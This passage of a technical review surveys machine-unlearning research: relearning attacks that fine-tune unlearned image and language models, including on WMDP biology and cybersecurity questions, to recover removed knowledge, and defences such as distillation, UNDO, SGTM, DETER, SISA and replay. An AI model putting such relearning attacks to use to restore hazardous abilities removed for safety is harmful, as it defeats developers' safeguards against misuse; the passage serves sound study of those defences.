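Larger models needed less further training to recover, relative to their pretraining, whichever defence they had. The amount needed fell faster with size for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage grew. Rathi and Radford expect it to keep growing, but their largest model is much smaller than the models people use today. They also say the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn the topic from the few examples the filter misses.

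### Photographs that come back without retraining on them

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain exactly, so researchers don't need a filtered model as an approximate reference. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) used CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset that Hayes and colleagues used in their membership inference tests, and chose 500 of its 5,000 training photographs of aeroplanes for the models to unlearn.

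The test deliberately used 500 photographs of atypical aeroplanes. A retrained model recognises nearly all ordinary aeroplanes without having seen those particular photographs, so relearning them reveals nothing. It recognised slightly less than half of the atypical ones.

Their definition of resistance compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. The attacker trains each model further on the retain set R plus a few forgotten photographs, F_a. The test uses the remaining forgotten photographs, F_h, which neither model sees during this training. The unlearned model is resistant if:

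Acc( T(Θ′, R ∪ F_a), F_h ) ≤ Acc( T(Θ_R, R ∪ F_a), F_h )

Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R is the retrained one, T(Θ, S) is model Θ after further training on the set S, and Acc is accuracy on F_h. The score uses a fixed budget of further training and takes the retrained model's accuracy as the limit for the unlearned model. If the retrained model rises from 48% to 55% because training on a few strange aeroplanes helps it recognise others, the unlearned model is allowed to reach 55% too.

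When F_a was empty, Siddiqui and colleagues continued training on the retain set alone. Several unlearned models still went from about 50% accuracy on the forgotten photographs to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed the same. The methods that failed this test included circuit breaking, SCRUB and random relabelling, which trains the model to give the forgotten photographs random labels.

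Before the extra training, these unlearned models had about the same accuracy on the forgotten photographs as the retrained one, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. As with the Wikipedia text in *Deep Ignorance*, the extra training data can't have taught the models the answers, because the retrained model was trained on the same data and didn't learn them.

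The result also held when the 500 photographs came from all ten classes, with a larger network, and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with new photographs of the same kinds of object, the network relearned the forgotten photographs somewhat less strongly. Part of the effect therefore seems to depend on training again on the original data.

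#### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable models' weights stayed too close to the original model's. Those original weights fit both the retain set and the forgotten photographs. If unlearning moves the weights only slightly, more training on the retain set can easily move them back, so that the model fits the forgotten photographs again.

One of two tests measured the Euclidean distance between the weights of the original and unlearned models. Circuit breaking, SCRUB and random relabelling moved the weights very little. Two methods that train on the retain set while pushing the weights towards zero moved them further and resisted relearning better.

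The other test was to walk in a straight line from the original model, Θ_O, to the unlearned one:

Θ(t) = (1 − t) · Θ_O + t · Θ′, with t going from 0 to 1

At t = 0.5, for example, every weight is halfway between its values in the two models. Accuracy collapsed in the middle of the line from the original model to the retrained one, even though both had started training from the same random weights. It did not collapse on the line from the original model to the SCRUB model. SCRUB had slightly changed the original solution, while retraining had produced a new one.

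#### Pushing the weights away

If closeness is the problem, a developer can try to move the model away on purpose. Siddiqui and colleagues propose a family of methods that do this, and test three:

- **Weight distortion** adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the retain set.
- **Weight distance regularisation** trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
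- **Connectivity-based fine-tuning** trains on the retain set while raising the loss of the model halfway between the original and the current one, which creates a collapse like the one on the line to the retrained model.

Weight distortion and weight distance regularisation resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning was less effective. It produced the largest collapse halfway along the line but moved the weights relatively little, so weight distance seems to predict resistance better than the collapse does.

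Weight distance regularisation and connectivity-based fine-tuning also improved resistance to relearning when Siddiqui and colleagues applied them after SCRUB or circuit breaking. TAR, a method designed to make unlearned language models resist relearning attacks, did not help when applied after the same methods.

The methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, even though unlearning is meant to preserve what the original model can do. Siddiqui and colleagues' definition of an ideal method requires it to keep its test accuracy as well as resist relearning.

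Distance from the original weights can't be the whole explanation. Shuffling the original model's neurons would move its weights far without changing what the model computes, and ordinary further training would affect the shuffled model just as it does the original. A developer who optimised for distance alone could in principle end up with a similar model. Like retraining, noise and distance regularisation may force the model to work out much of its solution again from the retain set. Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an unlearned one, takes this further by starting from fresh weights.

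## Can a model that has seen the data be made as resistant as one that has not?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test whether a model that behaves like one that never saw the data is also as hard to retrain. (They are a different team from the Lee and colleagues who made MUSE.)

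### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues built two small test cases in which they controlled exactly what each model was trained on. In the first, the knowledge to remove was Korean. They trained an original model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a filtered model of the same design on the English alone. In the second, the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division. The original model, with 300 million parameters, learned all four arithmetic operations, while the filtered model was trained on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

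They then trained two students to copy the filtered model. One started as the original model, which could already predict Korean text, and the other started from random weights. For each token, the loss was the KL divergence between the filtered model's probabilities and the student's. Both students trained on Korean as well as English text, so they also had to copy the filtered model's poor predictions on Korean. Both reached a divergence close to zero.

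Finally, Lee and colleagues attacked the two students and the filtered model by training them on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point in training. The student that started as the original model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the filtered model. The pattern was the same for multiplication and division.

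This result is more discouraging for unlearning than the failures of RMU and circuit breaking. Those methods don't aim to reproduce a filtered model's behaviour, so their failures left open the possibility that a more accurate method would resist relearning. Here the student was trained with the filtered model as its teacher, matched it almost perfectly, and still relearned fast. The small remaining divergence probably doesn't explain this, because the fresh student also diverged slightly and relearned slowly.

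Measures that compare only outputs, such as KLoM and FADE, therefore can't show whether an unlearned model is as resistant as the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues had already found that image classifiers relearned fastest when their weights stayed close to the original model's. Comparing the two students makes the cause clearer, because they had the same teacher, text and training settings and differed only in their starting weights.

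### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who already has a filtered model has no need to copy it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the teacher with an ordinary unlearned model, in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the original model until it no longer shows the unwanted ability.
2. Train a network with random weights to copy the result, using the original training text without any labels.

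They tried three methods for the unlearning step: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and maximum entropy (MaxEnt), which pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability when it reads target text. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats and left the loss on English almost unchanged at about 5.

The distilled students were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models they copied, and some were nearly as resistant as the filtered model. The student of the RMU model in arithmetic was the least successful, probably because its teacher performed poorly. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher, and still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3%.

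A distilled student also copies behaviour that a filtered model wouldn't have. The MaxEnt teacher's predictions on Korean text are nearly uniform, and there is no reason to expect that from a model that was never trained on Korean. The student could therefore match the filtered model's resistance and still fail a test of retrain equivalence on its outputs.

The distillation step takes a lot of compute because the student trains for as many steps as the original model did in pretraining. Running a teacher of the same size adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six for each token, so distillation takes roughly a third more compute than pretraining on the same text. The method saves labelling, since the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the training data. It also suits companies that already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, because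 they only have to add the unlearning step.

### Damaging the weights only partly

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried keeping part of the old model. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), shrinks the unlearned model's weights and adds noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a fresh set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus 0.06 times a random number. When both are 1, none of the old model is left. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it recovers 95% of its performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

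They scored the result by how far it closed the gap to the filtered model:

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is a model's performance on the target material after an attack. For example, if the unlearned model solves 90% of multiplication problems after the attack, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 60%, R is (60 − 90) / (50 − 90), or 0.75. A score of 1 means the UNDO model is as resistant as the filtered one.

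Damaging the model more made it more resistant, but repairing it then took longer. For Korean, this trade-off was roughly linear. For arithmetic, resistance did not improve much unless α was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance with 60–80% of the compute.

That percentage counts training steps, so it leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. If the steps are of equal size, a teacher as large as the student adds a third, which brings the range to about 80–107%. Distillation may then save little or no compute over training a filtered model, though it would still need fewer labels.

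UNDO resisted relearning better than sharpness-aware minimisation and representation noising, two methods designed for that purpose. Both methods lost much of their effect when Lee and colleagues extended the relearning attack from 40 steps to 500.

#### A larger model

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma 2, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, using the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. UNDO again slowed relearning, whether they started from RMU or MaxEnt. But they could apply only light damage, with an α of 0.25, because the model didn't recover from more. The original model scored 55% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. After damage and repair, it scored 49% with α at 0.25, 37% at 0.35, and 25% at 0.6, the same as guessing.

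They attribute this to too little repair training, which is plausible. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used to pretrain it. In the small test cases, repair at α = 0.6 took about 20% of the pretraining corpus for arithmetic and 35% for language. For Gemma, the same shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens.

With so little repair, UNDO offered about the same trade-off between resistance and general knowledge as the other methods. Gemma has no counterpart trained on filtered data either, so the test can't measure how far the result was from the reference.

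### Is distillation just filtering by another route?

RMU can be seen as a rule that makes a model produce noise when the text looks like the target topic and otherwise leaves its output unchanged. A student trained on this model's outputs learns something useful from ordinary text and only noise from target text, much as if someone had filtered the corpus. On this view, a small classifier could do the filtering instead. The classifier could also learn from a few labelled examples and then run over the whole corpus, so unlearning isn't the only method that saves labels.

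One reply is that a student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the text, and these can reveal what a filter took out. Suppose the novelist's removed pages say that one of her characters was born in Trieste, and a retained review says that another was born in Lisbon. When the original model reaches "was born in" in the review, it might give Lisbon a probability of 60% and Trieste 30%. A student trained to match those probabilities also learns about Trieste, which it would not learn from the review's text alone. Filtering the text is therefore not enough if the teacher retains the fact.

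This is a good argument against filtering the text and then distilling from the original model, but it doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining on filtered text, which involves no teacher. The argument also assumes that unlearning changes the teacher's probabilities on harmless text. If an RMU model leaves those probabilities unchanged, it will still give Trieste 30% when processing the review, and its student will learn the fact too. Lee and colleagues don't compare the two routes, so their results don't show how much leaks through in practice.

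The other, more practical reply is that a developer can test an unlearned model and adjust it before distilling it, whereas they can see a filter's effect only after training a model on the filtered text. Behavioural tests might also catch a harmful ability that the model pieced together from documents that each look harmless. But the developer still has to test the right things, because the student will learn whatever the teacher's outputs reveal on untested text.

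### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Distillation needs a finished model to start from. Shilov and colleagues instead intervene during training, with a method called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of the network for the target topic and deletes that part at the end.

They used it to remove biology from the Wikipedia models described earlier. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each position separately. Training then depends on how each article is labelled:

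| Label | What changes in training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model predicts as usual, but the other weights get no updates | Reserved only |
| Not biology | The reserved weights are switched off while the model predicts | All the others |
| None | Nothing | All |

Switching off the reserved weights on harmless text trains the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has trained on every biology article, but zeroing these weights should remove most of what it learned from those articles.

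#### Why it may tolerate missing labels

If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it with all its weights, and nothing removes that knowledge later. In SGTM, the missed article is unlabelled text, so it could also change any weight. But the model already relies heavily on the reserved weights to predict biology text, and Shilov and colleagues argue that these weights therefore absorb most of what it learns from the article.

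They looked for this effect in models trained on the children's stories, again with Spanish as the target. Even without masking, Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text. The evidence from the other weights is less clear, because both languages produced updates of similar size there.

A more direct test is how much Spanish the model learns from unlabelled stories. Shilov and colleagues define **leakage** as:

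leakage = (target tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabelled target tokens in SGTM's training data)

In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.7%. For a filter that missed the same text, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny.

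SGTM's advantage depends on incomplete labels. When the labels covered all the Spanish text, filtering kept Spanish out about as well as SGTM and did less harm to the model's English. When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish text, SGTM gave the better trade-off between keeping Spanish out and preserving English, although its final English was only about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

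#### Relearning biology

To test resistance, Shilov and colleagues trained the Wikipedia models further on an even mix of biology and other text and counted the tokens needed for recovery.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied to the unfiltered model | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter (biology) | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter (also medicine, chemistry and the environment) | 350 | 92 million |
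| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

On this measure, a model trained on all the biology articles was as resistant as one trained on none of them. The resistance was also substantial, since the corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion) and the attacker had to supply two thirds as much.

SGTM might have resisted the attack only because it was a worse model that learned more slowly, since its loss on general subjects was higher than the filtered models'. Shilov and colleagues checked this by attacking filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general loss equalled SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, so general weakness doesn't explain its resistance. However, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's early in the attack, so some of the knowledge was probably still in its remaining weights.

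On general subjects, SGTM did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model, matching one trained with 5% less compute (6% in other passages of the paper). The filtered models had no such penalty because they received extra training on these subjects. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, SGTM matched an unfiltered model trained with 38% less compute, compared with 7% less for the weak filter and 67% less for the strict one.

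In principle, one SGTM run could also produce two useful models, a complete one for trusted users and one without the target knowledge for everyone else. In this experiment, the complete model was poor at biology, with a loss equivalent to an 85% cut in compute. A looser version of the masking reduced the equivalent cut to 30% but removed less biology knowledge.

All these results are loss measurements on models with at most 254 million parameters, so they may not carry over to the abilities of larger models. SGTM also requires the developer to choose the topic before training, so it can't help a novelist who complains afterwards.

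### Training against the removed documents

A filter normally discards the documents it removes, but in *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of them to train the model to predict such text badly. They removed the most medical documents from a web corpus, cutting 20% of its tokens, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which increased compute by about 2%.

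The ordinary training between the ascent steps limits the damage that gradient ascent does to general abilities.

The method also depends on keeping separate running averages of past gradients for the ordinary steps and the ascent steps. The optimiser, the program that updates the weights, uses these averages to set each update. When Glarou and Jaggi shared the averages between the two kinds of step in a model with 113 million parameters, the loss rose by 11 nats instead of 0.5 on medical papers and by nearly 26 nats instead of 0.6 on biology papers. The model was no harder to retrain, so a very high loss after unlearning was again a poor guide to resistance.

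The researchers attacked each model by training it on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
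| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering alone. A model can therefore be made more resistant than document filtering alone makes it. The increase with model size is harder to interpret, because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler ascent steps for the largest model and trained only one model at each setting.

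RMU looks better here than in Shilov and colleagues' experiment because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model whose training data they had already filtered. The filtering had removed most of the medical text, so RMU had much less knowledge to hide. The result shows that RMU adds a little to filtering, but not how the two compare when the original model has learned the topic.

Gradient ascent made the model much more resistant to retraining when it was spread through training than when it was applied afterward. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to the finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, using the same removed documents, the model took only 1.06 times as many tokens to retrain as the filtered model without gradient ascent. When they spread it through training, the model took 13.5 times as many.

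#### What the attacker recovered

The factor of 20 is small in absolute terms. Each step of the attack used 40,960 tokens, and the filtered model with a billion parameters lasted two or three steps, while the DETER model lasted about 51. Those 51 steps used about 2.09 million tokens, only 0.01% of what the model had trained on.

Reaching the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed papers also didn't mean that a model had relearned medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on these answers was 1.37 nats above the unfiltered model's before the attack. By the time it caught up on PubMed papers, the gap had grown to 1.54 nats.

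This supports the earlier suspicion about Rathi and Radford's results, that a model can pass this kind of test partly by learning how papers are written. At a billion parameters, the filtered model's loss on PubMed papers started only 0.21 nats above the unfiltered model's, so there was little to recover.

The DETER model with 521 million parameters relearned some medicine. Its difference on the medical answers fell from 5.33 nats to 2.32, still larger than the filtered model's. In longer attacks on the two largest sizes, DETER remained more resistant than document filtering on these questions, but token filtering matched it by the end. DETER's advantage over the best filter is therefore much less certain than it appears from the PubMed counts.

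DETER also makes a model behave very differently from a filtered one. Before the attack, the billion-parameter DETER model's loss on PubMed papers was 8 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 nats for filtering alone. Elsewhere the difference from filtering was small, with general loss 0.03 nats higher and loss on biology answers 0.15 nats higher.

### Why the token counts don't share a scale

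Three studies report very different amounts of training in attacks on filtered models: 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi, 92 million in Shilov and colleagues, and about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues.

| | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.10 million | 92 million | 305 million |
| Endpoint | Same loss as the unfiltered model on medical papers | Same loss as the unfiltered model on Wikipedia biology | End of a fixed budget |
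| Topic | Medicine | Biology | Biological threats |
| Parameters | 1.03 billion | 254 million | 6.9 billion |
| Filter | Most medical documents, 20% of tokens | Four Wikipedia subjects | Keyword list, 8.42% of pretraining documents |
| Target tokens per attack step | 41,000 | 260,000 | About 30,000 |

The 305 million tokens are only a lower limit, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still resisting when the attack stopped.

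The other two figures do measure tokens to recovery, but they differ by a factor of about 900. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of text. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for pretraining, for the attack and for the test, so to catch up, a filtered model had to make up for the biology articles it had missed. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on web pages but attacked and tested with medical papers, so their attacker could gain a lot from learning the papers' style alone.

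The token count also depends on the attack settings. A single step in Shilov and colleagues' attack used 0.26 million tokens of biology text, so their experiment couldn't have produced a figure as low as 0.10 million. Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller steps and searched for the learning rate that overcame each model's resistance fastest, which also lowers the count.

The topics, filters and model sizes also differ, and each affects how much training an attacker needs. Dividing each figure by the number of pretraining tokens doesn't solve the problem, because it changes their order. The figure of 92 million tokens becomes the largest, at 2.5% of pretraining, compared with 0.06% for the 305 million and 0.0005% for the 0.10 million.

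Ratios within a study are safer because the attack and the endpoint are the same for every model. SGTM took as long to undo as a strict filter, and DETER took 20 times as long as a document filter. These ratios don't show that DETER is 20 times as resistant as SGTM, because the studies used different filters and different tests. Glarou and Jaggi leave a direct comparison with SGTM to future work.

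## Can unlearning reach the retrained model at all?

Some unlearning methods produce exactly the model that retraining would, but only if the developer prepares for deletion before training starts. Most methods for language models start with a finished model that was not prepared for deletion, and one large class of them provably can't match the retrained model reliably.

### Splitting the data in advance

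The best-known method that needs preparation is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the training set into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every answer. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

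The developer also divides each shard into R slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. Retraining can start from the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on the deleted example.

Suppose a million examples are split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Sharding limits retraining to 50,000 examples, or 5% of the data. With R slices per shard, slicing reduces the work within the shard to an average of 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the full amount, which is 67% here. A single deletion therefore takes about 3.4% of the compute of full retraining.

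The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the developer handles K requests together and they fall on random examples, the expected number of examples to retrain on is:

E[C] = N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

N is the size of the training set, and 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard contains at least one deleted example. With 20 shards, 60 requests already mean retraining on about 95% of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues measured the speed-up on three classification tasks, using 20 shards and 50 slices:

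| Data set | Requests | Share of data to retrain on (formula) | Measured speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 34% | 4.63× | Under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 60% | 2.45× | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 39 | 86% | 1.36× | 19.45 points |

The formula covers only sharding, and slicing saves some more. The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Accuracy fell so far because each model trained on only about 64 photographs per class. Another test used ten shards and started each model from a network pretrained on public photographs. This cut the loss in accuracy to less than one point, but the public photographs can't be deleted in the same way.

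SISA meets the definition of exact unlearning for its own training procedure, but the retrained "model" it matches is another collection of 20 small models, not the single large model the developer might have preferred.

This would be a poor trade-off for a language model, because each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text and all of them would have to run for every token. A majority vote also suits class labels better than other outputs, and *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed new ways of combining the models for tasks such as generating data. Text is also harder to confine to a shard, because a developer can keep one novelist's 200 pages together but can't do the same for every fact that someone may later want removed.

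### Calculating where retraining would end

Guo and colleagues, who gave the (ε, δ) definition, avoid retraining by estimating its result. For a convex loss, they update the weights with one Newton step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* is the original set of weights and Δ is the gradient of the loss on the removed record, including its share of any penalty on large weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss on the remaining records curves around w*.

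Suppose a model with one weight fits a single number to the values 2, 4 and 9 by least squares, which gives their mean, 5. When the 9 is removed, Δ is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 and H is 2 + 2 = 4. The step gives 5 − 8/4 = 3, which is exactly the mean of 2 and 4.

The step is exact for least squares because that loss is quadratic. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, it leaves a small error, which Guo and colleagues hide by adding noise during training. The errors add up over successive deletions, and the developer has to retrain when their total exceeds what the noise can hide. In a test on scene photographs, accepting a fall in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining was needed. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training.

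For an 8-billion-parameter language model, the Hessian H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Inverting it would take roughly 5 × 10²⁹ operations, about a thousand times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Approximations could reduce the computation, but the error bound holds only for convex losses, so it doesn't apply to language models.

Even when the loss is convex, unlearning is harder if the model has many parameters. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step then isn't enough to remove even a single record, because the noise needed afterward is large enough to damage what the model should keep. For m removed records out of n, the noise needed after t steps is of order (m³/n)^(2^(t−2)). With one record removed out of 10,000, and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 after one step and 0.0001 after two.

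Guo and colleagues used a language model in one experiment, but only to turn film reviews into numbers for a linear classifier. The certificate covered the classifier's training data, not the text used to train the language model.

### Replaying a recorded training run

More recent work has achieved exact deletion in language models by recording the training run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) logs which examples go into each small batch, together with the random seed, the learning rate and the position in the run. To delete some examples, the method returns to a checkpoint saved before the first of them arrived and replays the rest of the run, replacing each deleted example with a dummy that contributes nothing to the loss.

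He tested this on Pythia, a public family of language models, by continuing the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 20,256 examples and then deleting a random 5% of them. All 2,775,208,960 parameters in the replayed model were identical to those from a separate run that had used dummy examples in place of the deleted ones. The optimiser's state matched too, so any further training would proceed identically.

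But the replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183. When 20 deleted examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the first tends to come so early that the developer has to repeat about 95% of the run on average, even with a checkpoint right before it. Replay saves more time when all the deleted examples came late in the run.

The log for this run takes up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a checkpoint, but the developer must have kept both from the start. The tests covered less than an hour of further training on a single GPU, so they don't show that replay would work for pretraining on thousands of GPUs.

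Other recent methods confine the influence of deletable data to a small addition to the model. S3T, for example, trains separate groups of add-on weights on separate parts of the fine-tuning data. As with SISA on a pretrained network, deletion then takes less compute but doesn't remove the influence of the data used to train the base model.

### Gradient ascent and the order of training

A developer without logs, shards or a certificate has only the finished model and the forget set. **Local unlearning** means changing the model using only gradients computed on the forget set. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO are local methods.

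Yu, He, Goyal and Arora (2025) proved that, in linear regression with more weights than examples, the outcome of local unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned its training data. Training has two stages, A and B, with different data. In each stage, the model fits the new data while a penalty keeps its weights close to their values at the start of the stage. θ_AB and θ_BA are the models trained with A first and B first, respectively.

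Both models then go through t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set. With probability 1, there are positive constants c and ρ such that, for all sufficiently large t:

(1/m) · ‖X_test (θ_AB⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ_BA⁽ᵗ⁾)‖² ≥ c · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

X_test contains m test inputs, so the left side is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The right side grows exponentially, so two models trained on the same data in opposite orders eventually move further apart as they unlearn the same examples.

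Now suppose both models should match the same retrained model within a tolerance τ. If both do, they are at most 2τ apart, so when the gap between them exceeds 2τ, at most one can be close enough.

#### An example with two weights

Let the prediction be the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. There is one example to forget, with inputs (1, 0) and target 12, and one to retain, with inputs (1, 1) and target 18. Each stage of training minimises the squared error plus the squared distance from the starting weights, which works out to:

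θ = θ_start + x · (y − x·θ_start) / (‖x‖² + 1)

Starting from (0, 0), the two orders give:

- **Forget example first:** the weights move to (6, 0). The prediction for the retained example is then 6, which is 12 too low, so each weight rises by 12/3 = 4, to (10, 4).
- **Forget example last:** the retained example moves the weights to (6, 6). The prediction for the forget example is then 6 too low, so the first weight rises by 6/2 = 3, to (9, 6).

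The retrained model learns only the retained example, so its weights are (6, 6) whichever order the original model used. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 doubles the first weight's distance from 12 at each step and never changes the second weight.

| Ascent steps | Forget example first | Forget example last | Gap in the first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 4) | (9, 6) | 1 |
| 1 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) | 2 |
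| 2 | (4, 4) | (0, 6) | 4 |
| 3 | (−4, 4) | (−12, 6) | 8 |

The model that learned the forget example last matches the retrained model exactly after one step of gradient ascent on that example, then moves away from it with further steps. In this linear setting, one ascent step of the right size always undoes the last stage of training. The other model learned the retained example last, and the forget example affected how much that later training changed both weights. Gradient ascent on the forget example leaves the second weight at 4, so this model never matches the retrained one.

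### Four histories, three methods

To test whether the same thing happens in language models, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The training had four stages: instruction following, facts about TOFU's fictional authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set and came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order.

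They then made each model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the current model with the original. This produced 60 unlearned models. The forget score is the drop in the average log-likelihood of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases.

After gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the forget score ranged from 2.9 to 14.9, depending only on when the model had learned to refuse. A fall of 2.9 nats divides a probability by about 18, and a fall of 14.9 by about 3 million. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

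Differences in forgetting speed could explain some of this. Models that forgot more slowly often kept more of their other abilities, so stopping each model at the same forget score might have brought their mathematics scores closer together. But speed can't explain all of it, because with a higher learning rate, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned the refusals last was the slowest to forget them and also lost the most on retained material.

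#### The recency effect

Unlearning was slowest when it came immediately after the model had learned the refusals. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect, and found it in every combination of model and method except SimNPO on the smallest Qwen model. Order still mattered when they repeated some runs with a different learning-rate schedule, and with four random seeds on that Qwen model.

Part of the reason is probably that no later training had weakened the refusals. Gradient ascent also starts slowly on text that a model predicts confidently, because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the model's output scores is a tenth as large as at 0.9. But initial confidence isn't the whole explanation, because some pairs of Llama models gave almost identical predictions on both the forgotten and retained material before unlearning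 and still diverged within a few steps.

The linear example shows the opposite pattern, since the model that learned the forget example last moves away from its target faster. The theorem implies that order matters, but the recency effect is a separate, experimental finding.

### Which methods escape the theorem

Yu and colleagues conclude that when training has several stages, an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, not needing to know the model's history, and matching the retrained model.

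The theorem doesn't apply to SISA or replay, because they change how the developer trains or records the original model. It also doesn't apply to certified removal, because the Hessian depends on the retained data, or to any method that adds ordinary training on the retain set, as many of the language-model methods in earlier sections do. The theorem has to exclude methods that use the retained data, because retraining is one of them.

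This excludes many current methods, but it doesn't show that those methods succeed. For example, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set did badly in Cho and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues also doubt that methods using retained data will scale well, because the amount of data these methods need tends to grow with the variety of what the model has learned.

Knowing the history isn't always enough either. In the two-weight example, a developer who knows that the forget example came last can get the right model by stopping after one step. If the forget example came first, no number of steps will produce the right model.

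### A separate target for each history

The argument that at most one model can succeed assumes that both histories have the same retrained model as their target. This is questionable because retraining is supposed to repeat the original training procedure, including the order of its stages. The target for a model that learned A and then B should be a model that learned the retained parts of A and then those of B. A model trained in the opposite order should have a different target.

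The theorem proves much less if the two unlearned models have separate targets. The models may then differ because their targets differ, so the gap between them no longer shows that either is wrong.

The objection doesn't invalidate the experiments, however. Yu and colleagues moved only the refusals, so removing them from any of the four histories leaves the same three stages in the same order. All four models then have the same target, apart from retraining noise, and they can't all match it if their forget scores differ by 12 nats. The two-weight example also has a single target, and one of its models can never reach it.

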